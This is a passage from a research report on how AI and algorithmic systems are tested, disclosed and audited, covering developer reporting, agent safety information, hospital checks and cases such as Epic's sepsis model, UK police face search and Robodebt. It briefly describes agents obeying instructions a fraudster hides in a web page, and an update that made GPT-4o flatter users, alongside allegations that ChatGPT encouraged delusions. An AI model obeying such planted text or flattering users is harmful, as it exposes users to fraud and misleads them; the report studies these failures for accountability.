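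Since 2024, central government departments in Britain have had to publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with people directly. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025. The National Audit Office had earlier surveyed 87 government bodies and found that 37% were already using AI, mostly in one or two ways. The two figures don't cover exactly the same tools, because some of the tools in the survey would not have needed a record, and a record can describe an algorithm that isn't AI.

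A British record has a section where the department lists any impact assessments it has made, so readers can learn that an assessment exists even if the department has not released it. But the department writes the entry itself, and a reader who sees only "data protection impact assessment completed" can't judge the quality of the assessment.

### Published audits in poorer countries

Few inventories of AI systems exist outside rich countries. In a working draft of July 2026, Eticas, a company that sells AI audits, found fewer than twenty published external audits or assessments over ten years, compared with 234 known public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone.

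If there were 19 such publications and each covered a different one of the 234 algorithms, they would have covered only 8% of them. The real share for Latin America is probably lower, because some of the audits may concern other regions or private companies, and the 234 include only the algorithms that somebody has identified.

Eticas has a commercial interest in showing that audits are scarce, and its draft may change. A search for published work also misses reports that a ministry or development bank does not publish, and may miss those in less widely read languages. The draft counted outside assessments, so it does not show how many of the 234 algorithms had a self-assessment and how many had no assessment at all. Still, only a very large error in the count would change the main result. If the search had missed four out of five published audits, the true total would be under a hundred,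 less than half the number of known algorithms in one region.

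## What developers and users of AI report about their own testing

Official auditors examine only a small part of the AI in use. Most of what outsiders know about how the rest is tested comes from the organisations that build or use it. Developers publish some test results when they release a model, and organisations that use AI answer surveys about how they check it. A search of published reports will miss tests whose results developers keep private, while surveys will probably overstate how much testing is done, because a hospital manager, for example, can count a glance at the vendor's figures as an evaluation.

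### What developers publish about their models

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined what developers had published at the release of 186 foundation models, another name for general-purpose models. They also gathered 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders, including research papers and public leaderboards. They scored the detail of the reporting from 0 to 3 on each of seven kinds of social impact. The examples in this table are invented:

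| Score | What the developer or evaluator reported | Example for bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | – |
| 1 | A vague mention | "Our model can show bias" |
| 2 | A result, with little about the method | "Our model scores 85% on a bias benchmark" |
| 3 | A result with enough detail to understand it | The same score, with the test questions, the settings and the groups compared |

For financial and environmental costs, developers could also earn points by describing their hardware or their use of resources.

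Developers averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators 2.64. The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers, who scored 0 on every subject they left out. Outside evaluators were scored only on the subjects they chose to study, so a university team that tested a model for bias lost no points for ignoring its energy use. Reuel and colleagues also accepted outside research papers only if they had passed peer review, and reviewers usually insist on a description of the method.

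The study's figures can be used to distinguish reporting nothing from reporting with too little detail. The last two columns below are calculated from its quarterly averages for reports at release.

| Social impact | Models with nothing reported (of 186) | Average score, all models | Average score where the developer reported something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 93 (50%) | 0.9 | 1.8 |
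| Financial cost | 100 (54%) | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Environmental cost | 109 (59%) | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 121 (65%) | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 125 (67%) | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Privacy | 154 (83%) | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and content moderators | 171 (92%) | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| **All seven** | **67% of all entries** | **0.56** | **1.7** |

The overall average here is 0.56. The 0.77 figure is higher, probably because it also includes results that developers published after release. Developers that reported something averaged 1.7, so a little over half of the gap between release reports and outside evaluations comes from developers that reported nothing. The rest is a difference in detail, which peer review may partly explain.

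Developers also differed widely. Google had the highest average, at 1.30, while xAI, Tencent and nine others scored 0 on everything.

Outside evaluators can't fill all these gaps. None of the outside sources covered the working conditions of data labellers, because only the developer knows whom it hired and on what terms. Outsiders concentrated on American models, followed by Chinese ones, probably because these are the most popular. Some of the "third-party" results came from competitors. Twenty of the 248 later sources were by developers that had tested their own models alongside other companies', and a company has an interest in finding that its rivals do worse.

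The scores measure how fully someone described a test, not how good the test was. A developer can score 3 for a poor test it describes in full, but scores 2 for an excellent test if it publishes only the result. Reuel and colleagues also looked at models separately from any particular use, so a perfect score for a model would not cover a hiring tool built on it.

### The decline in reporting on bias and the environment

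Reuel and colleagues found that developers had come to report less over time, particularly about environmental costs and bias. Grouping their quarterly averages by year gives this picture:

| Year of release | Models | Average score for bias | Average score for environmental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 2025, first three quarters | 47 | 0.57 | 0.23 |

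Environmental reporting fell much more than reporting on bias. The average for bias rose from 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in the third, but only 11 models came out in the third quarter, too few to show that the trend had reversed.

Reporting also declined within individual companies, so the fall in the average can't be due only to newer companies, which report less, making up more of the sample. The researchers compared successive models from the same company. Meta published detailed bias results for its early models, OPT and the first two versions of Llama, but only vague mentions for its latest. Google and Anthropic showed similar declines.

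### The reasons developers gave

In September 2025 the researchers interviewed ten people who worked on developing, evaluating or governing models. The interviews lasted 45 to 90 minutes, and the interviewees spoke anonymously.

Several described testing as a business decision. One said that companies often run such evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that offensive content gets attention because companies worry about their reputation and already treat it as a corporate risk. Bias and unequal performance are less closely tied to reputation.

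One interviewee said that developers consider bias to a reasonable extent but that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another called the environment a "touchy subject" and said companies report nothing about it because they don't want to look bad.

Developers also faced practical obstacles. Interviewees said that bias depends heavily on context and that many social impacts have no good tests. One non-profit developer lacked the staff to do this work. Developers can't work out the environmental impact of a model's energy use without knowing where the data centre is, and some companies that rent out computing power won't disclose even its postcode. But this can't fully explain the decline in reporting, since developers reported more about environmental impacts a few years earlier.

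The interviews suggest that when a report is missing, the company may have done some testing and published little of it, as in the remark about downplaying bias, or may never have run the test, as in the remark about product adoption. Ten interviews can't show which is more common, especially as few people outside Europe and North America agreed to take part.

### Safety information about AI agents

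An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, for example by operating a web browser or editing files. Most agents run on a model made by another company, so their developers can cite the model's test results without testing the agent. Those results miss much of what can go wrong with an agent. For example, a model that refuses to help with fraud in a chat window may, when used in an agent, obey instructions that a fraudster has hidden in a web page.

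For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) selected 30 prominent general-purpose AI agents that were publicly available by the end of 2025 and filled in 45 fields about each from public sources. Eight of the fields concerned safety, evaluation and social impact, for a total of 240 entries. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these (56%).

| Type of agent | Agents | Safety entries without public information |
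|---|---|---|
| Tools for automating business tasks | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat applications that can use other tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |

Only four of the 30 agents had their own published safety evaluations: OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers disclosed no results from internal safety tests for 25 agents. By contrast, nine developers published capability scores for their agents.

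Documentation of outside testing was just as hard to find. Staufer and colleagues found it for three agents (Claude, ChatGPT and Codex) and found no information for 23. The other four presumably had some information, but too little to count as documentation. Even when a company mentions a test, it may reveal very little about it. For example, an outside firm tried to break into HubSpot's agent product to check its security, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results.

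The researchers used "none found" when they could find no public information and "none" when they had confirmed that something did not exist. The empty entries fall under "none found". The companies had four weeks to correct the index before publication, which makes it less likely that the researchers overlooked many public documents, but only 23% responded and only four of the 30 made substantive comments. Companies may also have run tests that they didn't publish, and those that sell to businesses may show their results to customers in confidence.

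Many companies that sell agents to businesses do publish security certificates and statements about data protection. Like HireVue's certificates, these don't show how the product behaves, for example how often an agent deletes the wrong file or messages the wrong customer.

The amount of safety information a developer publishes does not prove whether an agent is safe or unsafe. Security researchers found several weaknesses in Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, for which Staufer and colleagues could find no published safety evaluation or outside test. But Claude Code, the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, is also among the eight agents with known incidents or reported security concerns. Well-known products may have more reported problems because researchers examine them more often.

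The index leaves out agents built for a single field, so it would not include an agent that only screens job applicants. It also describes the market as of 31 December 2025, and developers have released many new agents since then.

### Hospitals that check their own predictive models

Hospitals provide some of the best survey evidence on deployers. Many American hospitals use predictive models to estimate, for example, which patients are likely to deteriorate or miss an appointment. A local evaluation tests the model on the hospital's own patients, because a model that works well in one place can produce mostly false alarms in another.

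In January 2025, Paige Nong and colleagues published in *Health Affairs* one of the first national studies of whether hospitals check their predictive models for accuracy and bias. They used responses from 2,425 hospitals to a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. According to *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025), an announcement from Nong's university, 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and of those, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias.

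The US health department's analysis of the same survey, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), suggests that many of the other 56% had checked some of their models for bias. It also reports a figure of 44%, but for hospitals that had checked *all or most* of their models. A further 29% had checked some or a few. In the 2024 survey, which the analysis also covers, the share of hospitals using predictive AI had risen to 71%.

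| Share of hospitals using predictive AI | All or most models, 2023 | At least a few, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | At least a few, 2024 | Don't know, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked accuracy | 63% | 80% | 71% | 82% | 15% |
| Checked for bias | 44% | 73% | 57% | 74% | 21% |
| Evaluated or monitored after launch | – | – | 58% | 79% | 18% |

So between 2023 and 2024, few additional hospitals began checking, but many extended their checks to more of their models. Almost no respondents said they had checked none of their models. For bias, 74% had checked at least a few, 21% didn't know, and the remaining 5% or so had checked none. "Don't know" was also a common answer in the Dutch government's survey.

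If 71% of hospitals used predictive AI and 43% of those could not say that they had checked most of their models for bias, then about three in ten American hospitals were in that position in 2024. (The survey covers general hospitals that the federal government doesn't run.)

### Which hospitals check less

The national averages conceal large differences. These are the shares of hospitals that had checked all or most of their models in 2024:

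| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a group of hospitals | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Owned by a state or local government | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| Non-profit | 72% | 55% | 56% |
| For-profit | 83% | 83% | 81% |

The share of independent hospitals that had checked most of their models for accuracy had not risen since 2023, when it was 44%. Among hospitals in groups, it had risen from 66% to 76%. Government-owned hospitals were well behind private ones on all three measures. For-profit hospitals' figures were unusually similar, which may mean that a few large chains gave the same answers for all their sites.

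Money and expertise probably explain much of the pattern. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that Nong and colleagues found more local evaluation at hospitals with higher margins and at those that developed their own models, which takes much the same skills as testing them. Nong pointed out that rural and poorly funded hospitals tend to buy models off the shelf, which a developer may have designed for very different patients. These hospitals therefore have the most reason to test a model locally, but often lack the money and expertise to do it.

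Hospitals that used models to predict inpatient risks were more likely to test them than hospitals that used models for billing or outpatient follow-up. The researchers suggested that hospitals may wrongly assume that administrative uses carry less risk. A model used to choose which outpatients get a follow-up call, for example, can leave a sick person without care.

### How far to trust the hospitals' answers

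In each hospital, one person answered the survey, typically the chief information officer. That person may be responsible for the models and has a reason to present the hospital as careful. Respondents had to say what share of their models "have been evaluated" using data from their hospital or group. They didn't have to say who did the evaluation, when, how many patients it covered or what happened if the model did badly. A hospital that had run a single test three years earlier could give the same answer, "all models", as one that compared error rates across ethnic groups every month.

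The survey also can't show how many hospitals used an independent assessor. The question about who was accountable for evaluating models offered only choices inside the hospital or its group: a committee, heads of department, a senior executive or IT staff. About 74% of respondents named more than one, which could mean that several parties check the models or that each assumes another has done so.

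Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for differences in size, ownership and location, but not for how careful a hospital is. If the hospitals that did not respond were half as likely to check most of their models for bias, the true share would be about 0.51 × 57% + 0.49 × 28.5% = 43%, instead of 57%. The gap between independent hospitals and those in groups is harder to attribute to flattering answers, since managers at both have reason to give them.

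### Generative AI in hospitals

All these figures on testing concern predictive models, and hospitals have since adopted generative AI very quickly. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, used the 2024 survey to ask whether the first hospitals to do so were also the most careful. They counted three practices: checking most or all predictive models for accuracy, checking them for bias, and monitoring them after launch. Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 47% did all three and 33% did none. (A hospital that had checked only some of its models counts as doing none, so the 33% doesn't mean that a third had never tested anything.)

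Among hospitals that already used generative AI or planned to within a year, those with all three practices were 12 percentage points less likely to be using it already than those with only one. Hospitals with more thorough checks may have waited for better evidence, but a survey taken at a single point in time can't establish the cause.

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of hospitals used generative AI by 2025. The share using generative AI tools built into their electronic records rose from 31.5% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. The paper describes overall use as having more than doubled, but that compares the 77% with the narrower 2024 figure.

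Richwine and colleagues report how hospitals use these tools, but not whether anyone evaluates them. The American Hospital Association (2026) has again included questions about AI adoption and use in its survey, so newer figures may follow. The survey will need a different definition of accuracy, because the earlier question gave sensitivity and specificity as examples, and those measures suit a model that predicts whether a patient will deteriorate. The most common generative tool, which 73% of hospitals used in 2025, listens to an appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. Evaluating it requires comparing the notes with what the patient and doctor said, and looking for errors such as a missing allergy or an invented symptom.

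## Outside tests and official inquiries into systems in use

Surveys and registers can record that a hospital or ministry checked its AI, but they rarely show how the system performed afterwards. Researchers, regulators and courts have looked closely at a small number of systems in use. In each case one can ask whether an ordinary assessment before launch would have caught the fault. In such an assessment, described earlier, a team tests the system on local cases, compares groups and considers what happens to the people it affects.

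| System | What anyone had assessed before launch | Who exposed the fault | Would an ordinary assessment have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's sepsis alerts in American hospitals | Accuracy, against the developer's own definition of sepsis | Researchers at a hospital that used it | Yes, with a clinical definition |
| Robot Laura, which warns Brazilian hospitals about deteriorating patients | Not reported | Auditors working for a development bank | Yes, by comparing age and sex together |
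| Rite Aid's face recognition in American shops | Not its accuracy, according to the regulator | Federal Trade Commission | Yes |
| Face search in the UK's national police database | Not reported | A laboratory working for the government | Yes |
| Robodebt, Australia's automated recovery of benefits | Legality, which government lawyers doubted | Tribunal members, courts and a royal commission | Yes, and the lawyers did |
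| A Latin American score for children at risk | How well it ranked children | Auditors brought in by the funder | Partly |
| Dutch checks on childcare benefits | EU law did not yet require a DPIA | Journalists, parliament and a regulator | Partly |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI's own safety tests | State attorneys general, who allege harm | Unsettled |

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection, can kill quickly if doctors treat it late. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software holds many American hospitals' patient records, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis score and alerts staff when the score is high. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops the condition than to a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

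In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at their hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of stays but caught a third of the 2,552 sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. The researchers had no ties to Epic, but their hospital used the product, so the test counts as a deployer's self-assessment under this report's definitions.

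Epic replied that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Those patients made up 7% of the sepsis cases, and the model issued about 38 alerts for every one it identified.

The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came partly from the definition of sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*, the developers dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so they had trained the model to predict what doctors already suspected. A later study, described in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), counted only the model's scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.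 Those scores ranked patients who got sepsis above the others just 53% of the time.

The model also did much better in some hospitals than in others. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests, and a study of nine hospitals found worse results where sepsis was more common (University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). At MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland, researchers randomly assigned emergency patients to care with or without the alerts. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics sooner and had better outcomes, according to Siwicki in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. Pharmacists were also notified in the trial, so the staff's response may have contributed as much to the benefit as the score did. Even a model with modest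 accuracy can help if a hospital organises its work around the alerts.

Epic released a second version in August 2022. It had begun work in February 2021, according to Becker's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, so the Michigan study, published that June, can't have started the overhaul. The new version uses the international definition of sepsis, and hospitals can tune it to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems:

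| | Original version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of alerts that were correct, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version was better at every site, but between 74% and 87% of its alerts were still false. The score at which it caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or give its nurses too many alerts to handle. Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 health care organisations still used the original version as of August 2025.

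Before switching on the alerts, a hospital could have found the original model's weakness by running the model silently for a few months and comparing its scores with a clinical definition of sepsis. Using Epic's definition instead would probably have confirmed Epic's result.

### Robot Laura and Rite Aid

An average can also hide a fault that affects one group. Robot Laura uses vital signs, such as blood pressure and oxygen levels, to warn hospital staff that a patient may be deteriorating. By 2021 it had processed 8.6 million patient visits at 40 Brazilian hospitals and clinics. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned the auditing company Eticas to examine the system. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes the results.

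The developer had deliberately set the tool to raise too many alarms. It predicted that 31% of men and 26% of women would die in hospital; the actual figures were 17% and 12%. This defensible choice kept missed cases to 5–6%. But among patients aged 18 to 39, only 39% of alarms for women were correct, compared with 68% for men. The tool also missed deteriorating women in that age group disproportionately often. Eticas recommended warning staff about these differences and recalibrating the model.

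The developer supplied the 2,874 records used in the audit, all from one hospital, so the figures for young women rest on few patients and may not hold elsewhere. However, a hospital could have run the same comparison on records it already had if it grouped patients by age and sex together.

From 2012 to 2020, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops to alert staff to people it suspected of earlier theft. In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, had loaded it with poor-quality images and had not tracked false matches. Staff followed customers, searched them or accused them in front of their families. The commission said the system raised more than 900 alerts for the same person in over 130 shops during one five-day period.

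The commission also alleged that false alerts were more common in shops in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and described the programme as a pilot in a limited number of shops, which it had ended three years before the commission acted. It settled, and the order barred it from using such technology for security for five years. If the complaint is accurate, a short trial in which staff recorded whether each alert was correct would have exposed the problem.

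### Error rates in the UK police database

British police have been able to search custody photographs by face since 2013, for example to identify someone in CCTV footage. The Police National Database holds about 19 million of these photographs, and forces run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The government upgraded the software in 2021, a year after the Court of Appeal faulted South Wales Police for not checking a different face recognition system for bias.

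Tests the following year found that the upgrade produced more false matches for women than for men, and that its performance varied between ethnic groups. The Home Office then commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to examine the software. Because the Home Office had bought the software, this was a second-party test.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the method. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 police images, with equal numbers from each ethnic group and sex. In 3,513 searches the volunteer was in the database, and the software ranked the right person first in all but three. In another 3,914 searches the volunteer was not in the database, so any match was false. How many false matches appeared depended on the threshold, meaning how similar two faces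 must be before the software reports a match:

| Threshold | Right person found | False match, white | False match, Asian | False match, Black | False match, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

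At a threshold of 0.80, the false-match rate for Black women was almost 100 times the rate for white women, a comparison that newspapers repeated. But the rate for white women was 0.1%, which in a test of this size is probably a single false match. At 0.75, the rates were 38.5% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, a twelvefold gap based on more false matches. At 0.90, the software made no false matches for anyone, but it found the right person less often, particularly among Black people, for whom it succeeded 87% of the time.

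The software's effect on the public depends on these rates and on whose faces the police search for. The laboratory estimated who would appear as the top false match, at a threshold of 0.70, if searches followed the pattern of arrests. Black people made up about 10% of those arrests but would account for 25% of the false matches. For Asian people the figures are 8% and 31%, and for white people 82% and 43%.

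The test may understate errors in practice, because the volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, whereas police inspectors later found officers uploading images that were blurred or showed several faces. It may also overstate them, because it covered only the software, and a trained operator and an investigating officer are supposed to review every match. The vendor, Cognitec, also points out that the police were using an outdated version. It told Biometric Update that later versions had much less bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

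### What the police did with the result

The Home Office received the laboratory's first findings in March 2024 and ministers heard of them that October, according to the policing minister's answer in Parliament (Jones, 2026, in *Police*). The public learned of them in December 2025. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, used internal documents to reconstruct what happened in between.

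The National Police Chiefs' Council learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Police forces complained after the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and the council reversed the change a month later.

The police had to weigh the bias against the loss of correct matches. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 would have lost about seven correct matches in every hundred. The forces saw a far larger fall in leads, so either many of the lost leads were false or real police images score much lower than the volunteers' photographs. To find out which, the council would have needed to count how many leads had turned out to be right.

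The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. But the Home Office said the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at that threshold. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of 0.80 or lower, where the gaps between groups are large.

Outside bodies did not know about the decision, so they could not object to it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only days before publication, although it had been in regular contact with the Home Office about such systems (ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025)). The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, concluded that the police had been using the technology "without adequate safeguards in place".

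Nobody knows how many people this harmed. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody had counted the people officers questioned after a false match. The government asked the police inspectorate to investigate, and the inspectors' report came out in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of press coverage, says that some investigators did not know a match is only a lead that needs corroboration, and that in a small number of cases officers relied on the match too heavily and took inappropriate action. This weakens the Home Office's main defence, that human review protects people from the software's errors.

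Essex Police, in contrast, responded to a similar warning by pausing its deployments of live face recognition, which scans passers-by. It did so after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks and before the regulator's audit began (ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026)).

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm that it says shows no statistically significant bias at suitable settings. Its *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published in November, promises a statute and an independent oversight body with powers to monitor compliance. Such a body could have asked in 2024 why the police had lowered the threshold again, but only if someone had been required to show it the test.

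### Robodebt

In Australia, the warning came before the system was launched. From 2015, the government used simple automation, without machine learning, to check the earnings people on benefits reported each fortnight against their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person did not supply payslips or another explanation, the system divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings for every fortnight.

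An invented example shows the error. The benefit is $500 a fortnight. A claimant can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and each further dollar earned reduces it by 50 cents. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and correctly claims the full benefit for the other half.

| For each of the 13 fortnights on benefit | In reality | With averaging |
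|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | ($1,000 − $100) × 0.5 = $450 |
| Benefit due | $500 | $50 |

Her annual income is 13 × $2,000 = $26,000, or $1,000 a fortnight averaged over the year. She would therefore get a bill for 13 × $450 = $5,850 even though she owed nothing. Averaging gives the right answer only if earnings are steady, but people who move in and out of work are the most likely to claim benefits.

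Lawyers in the social services department advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law, which required officials to look at income fortnight by fortnight. The royal commission that reported in July 2023 found that the proposal put to the cabinet left this out. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal and kept using the method until November 2019. By then it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 430,000 people.

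Anyone who had tried the calculation on a few seasonal workers would have found the flaw, so a lack of technical evidence doesn't explain the failure. Outside scrutiny didn't prevent it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official, investigated in 2017 and recommended improvements without challenging the legality of averaging. The royal commission found that the departments had misled the ombudsman's office. An assessor would have needed the legal advice as well as the formula, and a way to make ministers respond.

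### Failures outside the model

The Latin American child-welfare score shows that a model can pass a technical test and still have the wrong target. A ministry used the score to list children who might need help, drawing on 280 variables about 3.9 million children. Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not name the country. Eticas delivered its audit in March 2020, but the bodies that commissioned it never published it.

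The ministry described the score as a child's risk of having their rights violated, but the model predicted whether the authorities would place the child in a programme that separates children from their families. Of five candidate targets, this was the one the model could predict best. But many abused children never enter such a programme, because it is full, a judge decides otherwise or nobody reports the case. The score therefore led caseworkers to children who resembled past cases.

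The model had a high AUC, 0.94, but at the threshold that triggered an alert it missed 27% of the children who were later separated. Separation was also rare, affecting about 3 in 1,000 children. If the ministry had flagged the highest-scoring 5% of all 3.9 million children, it would have flagged 195,000 to find roughly 8,500 of the 11,700 who were later separated.

Eticas concluded that the model in practice detected poverty, because predicted risk rose as parents' education and their municipality's income fell. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence that the model had the wrong target. Poor children may really face separation more often, so a higher average score doesn't prove that the model overestimates their risk. Eticas had also publicly voiced this suspicion before the audit, and nobody else can check its unpublished report. Other findings don't depend on interpretation.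 The developers left children aged 16 and 17, and those without information about their parents, out of the training data, yet the ministry scored them every month. Indigenous children got higher scores than others even though the model did not include indigenous status.

A routine accuracy test would have ended with the 0.94 result. In an impact assessment, assessors who first asked what the score was for and whether the target matched that purpose would have had a good chance of catching the main fault.

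Much of the damage in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal came from officials' actions after a check. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to choose applications for manual review, and the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials also investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency. When they found a gap in the paperwork, they often reclaimed the entire allowance. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove they had paid €400 of the costs might have to repay all €10,000.

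Tens of thousands of parents suffered, and many lost homes or jobs. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. As in Australia, an insider had objected. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote that it had acted wrongly in one group of cases and should compensate the parents, but managers did not follow her advice.

A comparison of groups would have exposed the use of nationality but not the problem with the repayment rule. Even with a perfectly fair model, officials would still have ruined parents financially, although those parents would have been a more representative group. To see the full harm, an assessor would have had to follow a case from the flag to the final repayment demand.

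Some misuse appears only in a system's logs. Buenos Aires was legally allowed to use face recognition to find people on a list of fugitives. In 2022, as Galdon Clavell and Magaard recount, experts appointed in a court case found that officials had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the list, and the court declared the system unconstitutional. Testing the software before launch could not have revealed these searches, though an assessor might have asked who could run them and who would check them.

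### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

The allegations against OpenAI are more recent, and no court has ruled on them. Florida sued the company in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, Tech Policy Press reported that month. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

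OpenAI tests its models before release, but its account of the April 2025 update that led GPT-4o to flatter users shows how such tests can fail. The new version did well in standard evaluations, and users in a trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway. Later that year, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Tests of single answers would miss this, so an assessor would have to simulate conversations lasting hours or days.

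It will be hard to establish whether chatbots cause suicides. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, who number in the hundreds of millions, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. Some of these people will die by suicide whatever a chatbot does, and others may live because of what it told them. A transcript can show that the chatbot gave a terrible answer in one case, but to estimate its overall effect, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and did not use it.

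### Why these cases can't show how often systems fail

Most of these cases became known because something had gone badly wrong. Inquiries and lawsuits usually follow complaints, so they tend to cover systems that have failed. Suppose a country has 1,000 systems, and investigators examine the 20 with the most complaints and find serious faults in 18. That result would be unsurprising whether 50 or 500 of the 1,000 systems were faulty. The 90% failure rate among the investigated systems is therefore almost no help in estimating how many of the others are faulty.

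Selection can also keep failures out of the published record. The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard that people often do not know AI is affecting them and so are unlikely to complain. Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana but could not get access to it. Eticas finished three audits of deployed systems in Latin America but could publish only one in full.

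Systems that were not selected because of a scandal would give better evidence of how often problems occur. Between 2022 and 2026, Galdon Clavell, Magaard and their colleagues assessed thirteen projects in Africa, Asia and the Pacific with a German development programme, including landslide warnings in Rwanda and a tool that estimates coffee yields in Uganda. They found risks worth acting on in all thirteen. But the teams had volunteered, most of the systems were at an early stage, and a risk such as too few women in the training data is far less serious than a false debt. Eticas also sells assessments, and an assessor who looks for something to improve will usually find it. To learn how often deployed systems cause serious harm, somebody would have to draw a random sample from a reasonably complete register and examine every system in the sample, including those with no complaints.

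## Studies of whether assessments find and prevent harm

Investigating a failed system can show what an assessment missed, but not whether assessments work in general. To learn that, researchers have to study the assessments themselves, checking whether published reports support their conclusions, whether a method helps assessors notice more harms, whether organisations then change their plans, and whether people suffer less harm. None of the AI studies described here measured a fall in harm. The closest evidence comes from Indian factories, where researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors and then measured pollution.

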